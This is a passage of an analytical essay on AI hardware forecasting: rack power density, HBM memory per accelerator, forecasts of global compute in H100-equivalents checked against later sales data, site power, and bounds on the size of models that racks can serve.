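The sample adds to the effect, because enterprise data centres make up 53% of Uptime's 2026 respondents and cloud, hosting and software companies 6%, although the largest cloud companies buy most of Nvidia's accelerators. Results from even a perfect sample of sites would change slowly, because a survey covers all installed equipment, not just the new products on a roadmap. More than a quarter of Uptime's respondents work in buildings over 15 years old, and 18% keep servers for six years or longer.

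The 2026 figures show how weak the link is. About 6% of sites have a typical density of 30 kW or more, and the rest average 7.8 kW. If the overall average is 11 kW, the dense sites must average about 61:

0.94 × 7.8 + 0.06 × 61 ≈ 11 kW

If the racks at those dense sites drew 70% more power, roughly the increase from the GB200 rack to Rubin's, the average would rise only to about 13.6 kW. If instead the share of dense sites doubled and their racks stayed the same, the average would reach 14.2 kW. Someone who knows only the average cannot tell these two cases apart, though the first calls for new cooling and power equipment in a few buildings and the second for many more buildings equipped for dense racks. Likewise, a correct forecast of Nvidia's next rack is almost no help in predicting the average without knowing how many sites will install one.

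Surveys are more useful for tracking how widely high-density racks have spread. The share of sites with at least one rack of 30 kW or more rose from 19% to 24% in the year to spring 2026, and 70% of respondents told Uptime they planned to build or upgrade high-density space in the following twelve months. Not all of this is for AI. Operators most often gave enterprise software as the reason for their densest racks, at 59%, compared with 21% each for training and running generative models.

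### Trend lines for rack power

Projections of rack density often rely on vendors' roadmaps without making this obvious. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, plots density every two years, from 8 kW in 2016 to 250 kW in 2026 and 600 kW in 2028. A footnote attributes the 2028 figure to Nvidia's plans, though it assigns the 600 kW to Feynman instead of Rubin Ultra. Extending the chart's 2016–2026 growth of 41% a year would give about 500 kW in 2028. Even that estimate is not independent of Nvidia, since 250 kW is the limit of its current rack specification and slightly more than a Rubin rack draws. A forecaster who cited both IDC's curve and Nvidia's keynote in support of 600 kW would be counting one source twice. Uptime's analysts also expect the highest densities to follow Nvidia's roadmap.

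It is better to forecast each quantity separately. Panfil's (2025) slide deck for Vertiv, *Unit of Compute*, separates the peak for an AI cabinet (130 to 250 kW, then 250 to 600 or more) from the average across a group of AI racks (40 to 100 kW, then 100 to 250 or more). Vertiv, which sells equipment for dense racks, starts its forecast of the industry average at 15 to 25 kW, a range that includes AFCOM's 16 kW for 2025 but is well above Uptime's 9 kW.

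Upsite extends the AFCOM series to about 40 kW in 2027 and suggests that the average could be 100 kW by the end of the decade. The series has been a poor basis for extrapolating even one year ahead. It grew by 23% a year from 2021 to 2025, which implied just under 20 kW in 2026, but the surveyed average was 27 kW. Reaching 100 kW by 2030 would take growth of 39% a year from there. On Uptime's measure, the average would have to rise to nine times today's level, in an industry where 4 to 5 kW has been the most common density for more than a decade.

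### Extending the trend in memory per package

Memory per accelerator is easier to extrapolate because its history is public and exact. Nvidia's P100 had 16 GB in 2016 and the H100 had 80 GB in 2022. That is a factor of five in six years, or 1.31 a year:

growth per year = (80 ÷ 16)^(1/6) ≈ 1.31

Extending the line from 2022 gives 137 GB for 2024, when Nvidia began selling the H200 with 141 GB. It gives 179 GB for 2025, compared with 192 GB on the B200 and 288 GB on the B300. For 2026 it gives 234 GB, and Rubin has 288 GB, 23% more. Nvidia's own roadmap had Rubin's capacity exactly right, so it was more accurate than the trend here.

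The trend gives 306 GB for 2027. Nvidia planned 1 TB for Rubin Ultra, but the versions reported since have between 192 and 384 GB. If the product ships anywhere in that range, the trend will have been closer than the roadmap. At 256 GB, it would have 84% of the capacity the trend gives and 25% of what Nvidia planned. Anyone could also have made the trend forecast in 2022, before Nvidia published its plan.

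This success depends on which two products define the line. Other pairs of Nvidia packages, all on sale by 2022, give very different answers.

| Fitted from | To | Growth per year | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 16 GB (2016) | A100, 40 GB (2020) | 1.26 | 158 GB | 199 GB |
| V100, 32 GB (2018) | H100, 80 GB (2022) | 1.26 | 200 GB | 251 GB |
| P100, 16 GB (2016) | H100, 80 GB (2022) | 1.31 | 234 GB | 306 GB |
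| A100, 40 GB (2020) | H100, 80 GB (2022) | 1.41 | 320 GB | 453 GB |
| P100, 16 GB (2016) | A100, 80 GB (late 2020) | 1.50 | 894 GB | 1,337 GB |

A forecaster who drew the line at the end of 2020, with the larger A100 as the latest point, would not have been surprised by a terabyte of memory in 2027. The H100 did not raise Nvidia's maximum, and including those two flat years lowers the 2027 estimate by more than three quarters. A line through two points also fits them exactly, so the quality of the fit can't show that the line is fragile.

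The choice to measure memory per package matters almost as much. The P100 and H100 each had one compute die, and Rubin has two. Memory per die grew from 80 GB in 2022 to 144 GB in 2026, a factor of 1.16 a year, well below the 1.31 of the earlier period. Most of the apparent continuity since 2022 therefore comes from Nvidia putting two dies in one package. The same problem affects the 2027 forecast, because a trend in memory per package can't show whether Rubin Ultra will have two compute dies or four.

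Fits that use more products point to slower growth. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023), from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 47 accelerators and reports that memory capacity doubled about every four years, or grew by a factor of 1.19 a year. Starting from the H100, that rate gives 160 GB in 2026 and 190 GB in 2027. Rubin has 1.8 times the 2026 figure, while the smallest version of Rubin Ultra that Nvidia has reportedly tested would almost exactly match the 2027 figure. The two-point fit from the P100 to the H100 is steeper partly because it follows only one company's top data-centre product, while Epoch's data describe accelerators in general. Epoch's rate is safer for a mixed fleet, but it has been too slow for Nvidia's flagship since 2022.

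### How errors grow with the horizon

A single projected number also leaves out how uncertain it is. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this with historical cost data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock that later years do not reverse. They then stood at past dates, forecast from the data available then, and compared the results with what followed. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in the logarithm is

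K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The first term is the sum of the shocks still to come. The second arises because the estimated growth rate is itself a little wrong, and each further year repeats the mistake. It takes over once the horizon is longer than the record behind it. Farmer and Lafond found that a version with correlated shocks described the errors well across technologies with very different rates of progress.

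For the largest memory on any Nvidia data-centre package at the end of each year from 2016 to 2022, the simple formula has m = 6 and K ≈ 0.42. The typical error is a factor of 1.6 one year ahead, 3.0 four years ahead and 3.6 five years ahead. The one-standard-deviation range is therefore about 79 to 690 GB for 2026 and 85 to 1,100 GB for 2027.

These ranges are probably too wide. The formula assumes that shocks are independent, but memory per package stays flat for a year or two and then jumps, so a large change usually follows a small one. Farmer and Lafond also studied costs, which fall through many small improvements across an industry, whereas one company decides a package's capacity by choosing its stacks and dies. Still, six yearly changes are little data for a five-year forecast. The trend's 306 GB for 2027 may prove more accurate than Nvidia's terabyte, but a terabyte was just inside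 the calculated range, so the trend alone gave little reason to reject the plan in March 2025.

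## Effects of memory and power errors on forecasts of total compute

Forecasts of total compute seldom use memory per package or rack power directly. They estimate how many processors manufacturers can build and multiply that number by the speed of each, so a roadmap error affects the total only if it changes one of those two numbers. The best-documented calculation of this kind is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which sets out the hardware assumptions behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

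### From chips to H100-equivalents in AI 2027

Dean converts every AI chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), using operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The forecast has the world's stock growing from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, about 2.25 times a year. Two factors produce that rate:

growth in compute = growth in speed per unit of silicon × growth in silicon area = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

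The first factor continues a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's products. The H100 performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ on 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of area would therefore increase 2.5 times in three years, or 1.35 times a year.

The second factor depends on whichever supply is shortest: logic wafers (the silicon for the processors), advanced packaging, or HBM. Dean ruled out wafers as a limit before 2028 because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's leading production lines in 2023. TSMC and SK hynix planned to grow packaging and HBM supply, respectively, by about 1.6 times a year. Dean expected both companies to beat those plans and double output, then divided by 1.2 because the products were becoming harder to make, in HBM's case because of the move to 12-high and 16-high stacks. This gives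 about 1.65 for both.

| Year | Speed per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | Silicon made (H100-sized chips) | Compute made (H100e) | Stock at year end (H100e) | Power per H100e | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 3M | 2M | 4M | 1,300 W | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 5.5M | 5M | 8.5M | 1,000 W | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9M | 11M | 18M | 750 W | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16M | 25M | 40M | 700 W | 29 GW |
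| 2027 | 2.4 | 25M | 60M | 100M | 550 W | 62 GW |

The compute made each year is the product of the two columns before it. The stock is the running total of that compute, starting from about 2 million H100e made before 2023 and assuming that chips last roughly four years.

The table does not include memory per package. Dean lists a 768 GB accelerator, based on online rumours, and a 1 TB accelerator, both for 2027 or later, but uses them only to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run. Memory enters the stock forecast only as HBM output, which Dean assumes grows in step with the number of chips. That is correct only if memory per unit of silicon stays constant.

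Dean also used the stock to estimate the size of a training run. For a fictional model trained between July 2025 and February 2026, Dean assumed that the leading company used 9% of a stock of 18 million H100e and devoted 40% of that share to training, which gives about 650,000 H100e for training. Running for about 2 × 10⁷ seconds at 30% of their peak speed, they perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the figure in the forecast. A 10% error in the stock or in any other term changes this estimate by 10%.

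### Chips made and chips running

Dean's forecast for 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, while Dean forecast a stock of 18 million. Epoch's count barely covers chips made before 2023, so production is a fairer comparison. Dean's forecast production for 2023 to 2025 also totals 18 million, about 10% less than Epoch's figure. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year, compared with Dean's forecast of 11 million.

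Not all the chips sold are running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The forecast was 10% too low for chips sold and between 12% and 50% too high for chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives its sales estimates a typical range of about 1.5 times in either direction, so a 10% error is indistinguishable from noise.

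In 2026, sales stayed on or above the forecast's path. Epoch AI found in October that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with some sign of slowing that was not statistically significant. Dean's table shows annual output growing 2.3 times in 2026. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, cumulative sales would reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Allowing a quarter for installation, roughly 42 million would be running, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. To reach 100 million sold by the end of 2027, manufacturers would need to sell 47 million that year, only about 1.4 times as many as in 2026.

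Total compute was close to Dean's forecast, but there were errors in both of its factors, chip speed and the amount of silicon. The forecast required the average chip in 2026 to do 1.64 times as much per unit of silicon as an H100. Dean estimates that Blackwell does 1.25 times as much and Rubin 2.5 times, so nearly a third of Nvidia's 2026 silicon would have had to be Rubin to reach that average. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and TrendForce expected the Blackwell GB300 to lead Nvidia's 2026 shipments. Nvidia supplies over 60% of all AI compute, so the 2026 average was probably below 1.64. Other designers made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e because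 the newer chips are faster. Since total compute still kept pace with the forecast, factories must have made more silicon than Dean expected.

The unit of measurement may also start to matter. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, while Dean's projections for Nvidia's chips used 16-bit speeds. Epoch says the choice rarely matters, because a chip usually performs half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long. Rubin may be an exception. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that a Rubin rack would be 3.3 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack at 8 bits, and Dean assumed a gain of 2.4 times per package at 16 bits. If both are right, a Rubin package will count for over a third more in Epoch's units than in Dean's, and the two estimates of total compute will diverge in 2027 even if neither contains an error.

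### Packaging, wafers and HBM

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about as fast as Dean assumed. Epoch AI collected estimates of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that mounts processors and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Estimated capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC had planned for 1.6-fold growth a year.

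Dean was also right that logic wafers would not be the main limit. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. But 12% is Dean's 3% doubled twice, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The same article dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then became the tightest input, and Epoch expects it to remain so through 2027.

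HBM is the hardest input to check because sources measure it in different units. TrendForce projects that HBM shipments, counted in bits, will grow by 50–60% in 2027. Bits shipped already reflect losses in stacking, so the comparable figure is Dean's growth factor of 1.65, after the discount for difficulty. The forecast's silicon output grows from 16 to 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, so it requires slightly less HBM growth, a factor of 1.56, which is within TrendForce's range.

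Epoch AI found that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped on AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Bandwidth grows much faster than the number of bits because each generation of stack is faster. A forecaster who mistook the bandwidth growth rate for growth in memory output would expect nearly three times as much HBM in 2027 as TrendForce does.

The assumption of constant memory per unit of silicon was wrong, because memory per compute die grew by a factor of 1.8 from the H100 to the B300. If that change takes two years while silicon output grows 1.65 times a year, the number of HBM bits shipped has to grow about 2.2 times a year. Rubin has the same 288 GB as the B300, but on Dean's speed estimates it needs only 48 GB per H100e, compared with 115 GB for the B300. If Nvidia could switch entirely from the B300 to Rubin, 50% more HBM would support 3.6 times as much compute. For 2027,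 how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell therefore matters more than the growth of HBM.

TrendForce's estimate for 2026 is harder to accept. The firm puts HBM at 8% of all DRAM bits in 2025, 9% in 2026 and 13% in 2027. HBM bits would then have grown only about an eighth faster than DRAM as a whole in 2026, while Epoch estimates 2.5-fold growth in new compute that year, on chips with at least as much memory. Rounding and the delay between making a memory stack and selling the chip that carries it explain some of the gap, but one of the estimates is probably wrong. If TrendForce undercounted in 2026, its 2027 forecast may be too low as well. That forecast also depends on memory makers raising HBM's share of their DRAM wafers from 22% to 30%, even though ordinary DRAM has been more profitable.

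### Power per H100-equivalent

Dean's power figures were too low. The forecast gave 15 GW for 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 830 watts each. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at that date, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or 1,100 watts each. Epoch derived the chip count from the power using Nvidia's server specifications, so the 1,100 watts is not an independent measurement.

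The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported over 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a rated power of over 10 GW for the chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that whole sites draw roughly twice as much, or about 1,300 watts per H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 GW, or nearly 1,600 watts each, though it uses Amazon's own chips, which are less efficient than Blackwell.

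The error seems to come from treating rack power as site power. Dean allowed 1,700 watts for each Blackwell package. Nvidia's original rating of 120 kW for a 72-package rack works out to 1,667 watts per package, which leaves almost nothing for cooling, for network equipment elsewhere in the building, or for the 5 to 15 kW that server makers later added to the rack's rating. For Rubin, Dean allowed about 3,300 watts. A 220 kW rack uses 3,060 watts per package, so Dean's estimate, made more than a year before Rubin shipped, held up well for rack power, but it also leaves only 8% for the rest of the site.

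Power does not limit the stock of compute in Dean's model, so the power error leaves the forecast of 100 million H100e unchanged but raises the electricity needed to run them. If power at sites in 2027 exceeds the forecast by the same proportion as in 2025, AI would need 83 to 99 GW worldwide instead of 62. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI's draw in July 2026 as "tens of gigawatts", which is consistent with Dean's 29 GW for the end of that year, but also with twice that figure.

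### The authors' grading and the largest training runs

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that compute growth was mostly on pace. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the overall score. Averaging all fifteen equally would have raised that score to 75%. Epoch's sales counts support the self-assessment on chips, though the two groups are not wholly separate, since Epoch's article thanks Dean for feedback.

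The possible exception was the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it stressed that outsiders know little about training compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. Dean forecast that a run eight times that size would finish in February 2026.

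Dean's forecast gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million. Epoch puts OpenAI at 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so hardware can't explain the difference. The forecast was wrong about how many of its chips a company would commit to one model, and that error is larger than any memory or power error in the roadmaps. Forecasters of training runs should therefore spend more effort on how companies divide their compute than on refining estimates of gigabytes per package.

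Epoch's work on how long scaling can continue also depends on companies' shares of total compute. Dean checked estimates of the starting distribution against Epoch's earlier report *Can scaling continue through 2030?*, which put Meta and Microsoft at 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each at the start of 2024, and Google and Amazon at 400,000 to 1.4 million. The top of each range is three and a half to four times the bottom, far more than the uncertainty about any chip's specification. Epoch AI estimated in a 2026 article that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their growth can't exceed the industry's, and keeping up a fourfold yearly increase would mean more than doubling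 capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. On these assumptions, total chip output matters most to training forecasts from around 2030. Until then, a company can make up for a shortfall in total output by taking a larger share.

Epoch AI reports that the compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest single site has doubled its computing capacity every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If both rates continue, developers have to make up the difference with longer runs, several linked sites, or better use of their chips. Dean also adopted Epoch's estimate that chips become 1.26 times as power-efficient each year. With that gain, the largest site's power has to grow about 2.6-fold a year for its computing capacity to keep doubling every seven months.

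### When less memory means more compute

A missed memory target can raise total compute. If HBM is the scarcest input, the number of packages is

packages = HBM output ÷ gigabytes per package

If memory makers supply a billion gigabytes of HBM for one product, that is enough for 3.47 million packages at 288 GB each, or 5.21 million at 192 GB, which is 1.5 times as many. Total FLOP/s (operations per second) rises by the same factor if the compute dies are the same, as does total bandwidth if the memory is cut by using shorter stacks. TrendForce describes the choice of stack height within an HBM generation as this trade-off between memory per GPU and GPUs shipped. Shorter stacks also waste fewer dies, so at the bonding success rates used earlier, 97% to 99%, moving from 12-high to 8-high stacks multiplies these totals by 1.56 to 1.69.

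The extra packages still need processors, packaging and electricity, and the tightest of these sets the actual gain.

| Input | Recent evidence | Extra packages possible |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | same DRAM dies in 8-high stacks | 50–69% |
| Packaging | four designers used 80–85% of CoWoS output in late 2025 | 18–25% without new lines |
| Logic wafers | the same four used about 11% of advanced wafers | 50%, if they raise their share to about 17% |
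| Site power | 3.1 kW per Rubin package, including its share of the rack | none if every site is full |

The packaging and wafer shares come from Epoch AI. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, and a further increase would make room for the extra packages. However, that growth can't be counted again in a forecast that already includes it. For wafers, Epoch thinks AI firms can outbid phone and computer makers more easily than they can obtain more HBM, although capacity on the 3-nanometre lines that Rubin needs will be tighter than average. Power may be the hardest condition to meet. The additional 1.74 million packages would draw 5.3 GW in their racks alone, nearly three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

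With less memory, however, each package would cost less, so buyers could afford more of them. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. At the 63% share, removing a third of the memory would cut a package's component cost by about a fifth, so the same component budget would buy roughly a quarter more packages. HBM prices for 2027 are set to rise steeply, which would make the saving larger.

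The effect of a memory cut on total compute depends on how many packages it affects. Nvidia's reported cuts are to Rubin Ultra, which TrendForce expects to be a small share of 2027 shipments. If one Nvidia package in ten were a Rubin Ultra and its memory fell from 288 to 192 GB, the HBM saved would allow only about 5% more packages overall, even if nothing else ran short.

Nvidia has reportedly halved the number of compute dies in the Rubin Ultra package as well as cutting its memory, so the calculation has to use dies. A two-die package with 256 GB would have half the announced memory per die, so the same HBM would serve twice as many dies. A forecaster who assumed that HBM was scarce and relied on the one-terabyte plan would have predicted half as many Rubin Ultra dies as the memory could support. One who multiplied a forecast of packages by the announced speed of each would instead have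 overestimated compute by a factor of two.

A chip with more FLOP/s but less memory may not do more useful work. A model's weights take up a fixed amount of space, so any shortfall in memory reduces the space left for its KV cache. For example, Dean imagined an in-house inference chip for 2027 with 17.8 TB of HBM. A model of 10 trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 5 TB, and Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes. The remaining 11 TB or so of cache is enough for 440 copies of the model working in parallel. But a footnote gives the chip 360 stacks of 24 GB, a total of only 8.6 TB. That would leave 1.8 TB of cache, enough for about 74 copies, or a sixth as many with half the memory. Dean probably meant the larger total, because 12-high stacks of 4 GB dies hold 48 GB and 360 of them hold 17.3 TB.

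Epoch has begun to count inference capacity separately for this reason. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that measure, capacity for agentic work grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Cutting a package's memory could therefore raise a forecast of total FLOP/s but lower a forecast of how many AI agents the same chips can run.

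### A site with one gigawatt

On a site with a fixed power supply, rack density cancels out of total compute:

total FLOP/s = (site power ÷ rack power) × FLOP/s per rack = site power × FLOP/s per watt

One gigawatt can supply 4,000 racks that each draw 250 kW and hold 72 packages, or 2,000 racks that each draw 500 kW and hold 144 packages. Either way, it powers 288,000 packages. If Nvidia's Kyber rack is a year late and buyers put the same chips in the older Oberon design, a gigawatt still runs about as many of them.

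A wrong figure for the power of a given rack does not cancel. Assume that a forecaster plans for 72-package racks at 120 kW, Nvidia's first number for the GB200, and the racks turn out to draw 140 kW, the top of HPE's range for the GB300:

- at 120 kW, one gigawatt supplies 8,333 racks, or 600,000 packages
- at 140 kW, it supplies 7,143 racks, or about 514,000 packages

The forecast is too high by a factor of 140 ÷ 120, or about 17%. Using Dean's figure of 2.5 H100e per Blackwell package, it gives 1.5 million H100e instead of 1.29 million. The error is in the watts per package, so it would be just as large if the same packages were spread over twice as many racks. If the extra power also makes the chips faster, that usually recovers only a small part of the loss, which is why some operators cap their accelerators' power below the maximum.

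A larger error can come from the word "gigawatt", which in some figures means the power reaching the computing equipment and in others the power for the whole site. The industry is moving towards the first meaning. TrendForce reports that OpenAI will lease 8 "IT-GW", or gigawatts of equipment power, at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, enough for about 36,000 Rubin racks at 220 kW each. If a gigawatt covers the whole site, it can power only about 417,000 Blackwell packages at 1,200 watts each, using Epoch's rule that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The estimate of 600,000 would then be 44% too high. The rule is approximate, but it gives about a million H100e per gigawatt, close to the 0.9 million that Epoch's figures imply for OpenAI's mixed fleet.

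### What rack density does change

Rack density has little effect on a site's total cooling. Removing one gigawatt of heat takes at least 500 of the largest current pumping units, at 2 megawatts each, and about 12,000 litres of water a second if the water warms by 20 degrees, whether the heat comes from 4,500 Rubin racks or 1,700 Kyber racks. Density does determine how much water each rack needs and whether air can remove any of the heat, and therefore which buildings can be used. It also determines the building's electrical design, because a 600 kW rack needs the 800-volt supply described earlier, while a Rubin rack can use either system. Developers have to make these choices before construction, when the roadmap figure is usually the only one available.

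Too little rack density can also reduce total compute. The two-cabinet version of the GB200 rack, sold for older buildings, uses about 11% more power than the single rack. A gigawatt of rack power therefore supports about 493,000 packages instead of 545,000, or 10% fewer. Without the two-cabinet version, though, those buildings may have had no Blackwell racks at all.

Rack density affects total compute most through the time it takes to install hardware. Epoch AI's evidence on installation comes from CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 that had fallen to "within weeks", even as the company moved to denser racks.

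## Effects of rack memory errors on forecasts of model size

Rack memory matters more for forecasts of model size than for forecasts of total compute. A developer can train a model of almost any size on a large cluster, but a model spread over too many racks generates each word too slowly for users.

### Memory per scale-up domain

Most of the largest models are probably mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters can therefore be many times its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token. The ratio between them is the model's sparsity. The amount of arithmetic depends mostly on active parameters, while the memory needed for the weights depends on total parameters.

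No single package can hold such a model, so operators spread the experts over many packages. In every layer, tokens travel to the packages that hold their experts and back. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* says this kind of serving needs frequent traffic between GPUs. Rubin's links inside the rack are more than ten times as fast as the connection between a package and its host computer, which carries at most 256 GB per second. Operators therefore try to keep all of a layer's experts inside one scale-up domain, the group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. They can put different layers in different domains, forming a pipeline, because a token crosses each boundary only once per pass.

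Memory per package is a poor guide to a domain's total memory. Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB per package, but its domain has 2.3 TB in an eight-package server and 20.7 TB in a 72-package rack. Vladimir Nesov writes online about AI hardware and scaling. His *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) gives 49 TB for a pod of 256 of Google's Ironwood TPUs, 14 to 20 TB for a Blackwell rack, and 6 TB for a rack of Amazon's Trainium2. He argues that feasible model size scales with this memory, especially for reasoning models.

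Domain memory rarely limits the total FLOP of a training run. Training software spreads the weights and optimizer state (usually two running averages per weight) over as many domains as it needs. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, a model of 10 trillion parameters takes up 120 TB, or the HBM of six Rubin racks. A gigawatt of rack power supports about 4,500 such racks, and a model of 240 trillion parameters would fill only about 140 of them. Training also keeps intermediate results in memory, and clusters usually train several copies of a model in parallel, but a developer short of memory can run fewer copies. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model must generate long answers to learn from, which is expensive when generation is slow.

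### Nesov's bound

In 2026 Nesov quantified the serving limit. He assumed that each user should get up to 80 tokens per second. He also assumed that speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens using little compute and the full model checks them together, triples the speed. The model then has to make about 27 passes per second, or one every 37.5 milliseconds (ms). In his estimate, half of the memory holds weights, at 4 bits each, and the other half holds the KV cache.

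Let T be the time in milliseconds to read one full HBM stack. A GB200 rack has 24 GB stacks that each deliver 1 TB per second, so T is 24. The rack reads all its stacks at once, so T is also the time to read its entire memory. In a pipeline of N racks, each pass involves two kinds of reading:

- Every rack reads all its weights, which takes T/2. The racks work one after another, so the weights take N × T/2 in total.
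- The racks serve N groups of requests at the same time, and each rack reads only the cache of the group it is working on, 1/N of the total. Over the whole pipeline, the cache takes T/2.

The pass has to fit into 37.5 ms, which limits the number of racks:

(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5, so N ≤ 75/T − 1, rounded down

If 4-bit weights fill half the memory, each terabyte of HBM in a rack can hold a trillion parameters. The bound, in trillions of parameters, is therefore N times the rack's memory in terabytes.

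| System | Memory per domain | T | Domains in pipeline | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 |

The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 rack, but its bound on model size is lower because its taller memory stacks are no faster and so take longer to read. Rubin has the same capacity as the GB300 but reads it almost three times as fast, so its bound is four times as high.

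Nesov presents these figures as upper limits. They ignore network and processor delays, and he expects about 60 tokens per second in practice. Using 8 bits per weight would halve the figures. They also depend heavily on an assumed threefold gain from speculative decoding. If the gain were only twofold, a pass could take no more than 25 ms, Rubin's bound would fall from 83 to 41 trillion, and a single GB300 rack with full memory would miss the speed target.

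### The forecasts for 2028 and 2031

The bound gives the size of the largest model the hardware can serve, and Nesov estimated separately how large a model developers would want. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. From published experiments, he took the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters to be about 120 at 8-fold sparsity and 240 at 30-fold sparsity. For a given amount of training compute, the operation count and this ratio determine the number of active parameters.

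He also assumed that only 200 trillion unique tokens of training data exist. When the best ratio required more, he divided the shortfall equally between repeating the data and adding parameters. For 2028 he expected a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations, using 3 of the 10 gigawatts that a leading company would have by the end of 2027. At 30-fold sparsity, this requires 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the data available. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion, and trains on the data 2.1 times. Multiplying the active parameters by 30 gives a total of about 240 trillion.

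| Year | Training operations | Active parameters (trillion) | Sparsity | Total parameters (trillion) | Bound from hardware (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 8 | 10 | 20 to 27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 30 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 30 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 30 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 30 | 1,400 | none given |

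The forecast is below the hardware bound in every year, so Nesov concluded that training compute would limit model size from 2028 onwards, and that the largest model would have about 1.4 quadrillion parameters in 2031. The leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot check even the 2026 figure.

The forecast growth in model size from 2027 to 2028 depends on the roadmap. Total parameters grow eightfold. Active parameters would roughly double anyway, and the rise in sparsity from 8 to 30 multiplies the total by a further 3.75. Nesov thought 30-fold sparsity was not feasible in 2027 because such a model would need 96 trillion parameters, more than the 83 trillion Rubin could hold. He expected Nvidia's Kyber rack to make it feasible in 2028.

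### Testing the forecast against other racks

Nesov assumed a Kyber rack with 110 TB of HBM, from 144 packages with sixteen 48 GB stacks each. That was a quarter less than Nvidia had announced. Rubin Ultra may end up with far less memory, and Tom's Hardware has relayed a report that the Kyber rack will slip to 2028. The table applies Nesov's rule to the announced design and several alternatives. For the Rubin Ultra options, it assumes Oberon racks of 72 packages with eight stacks each.

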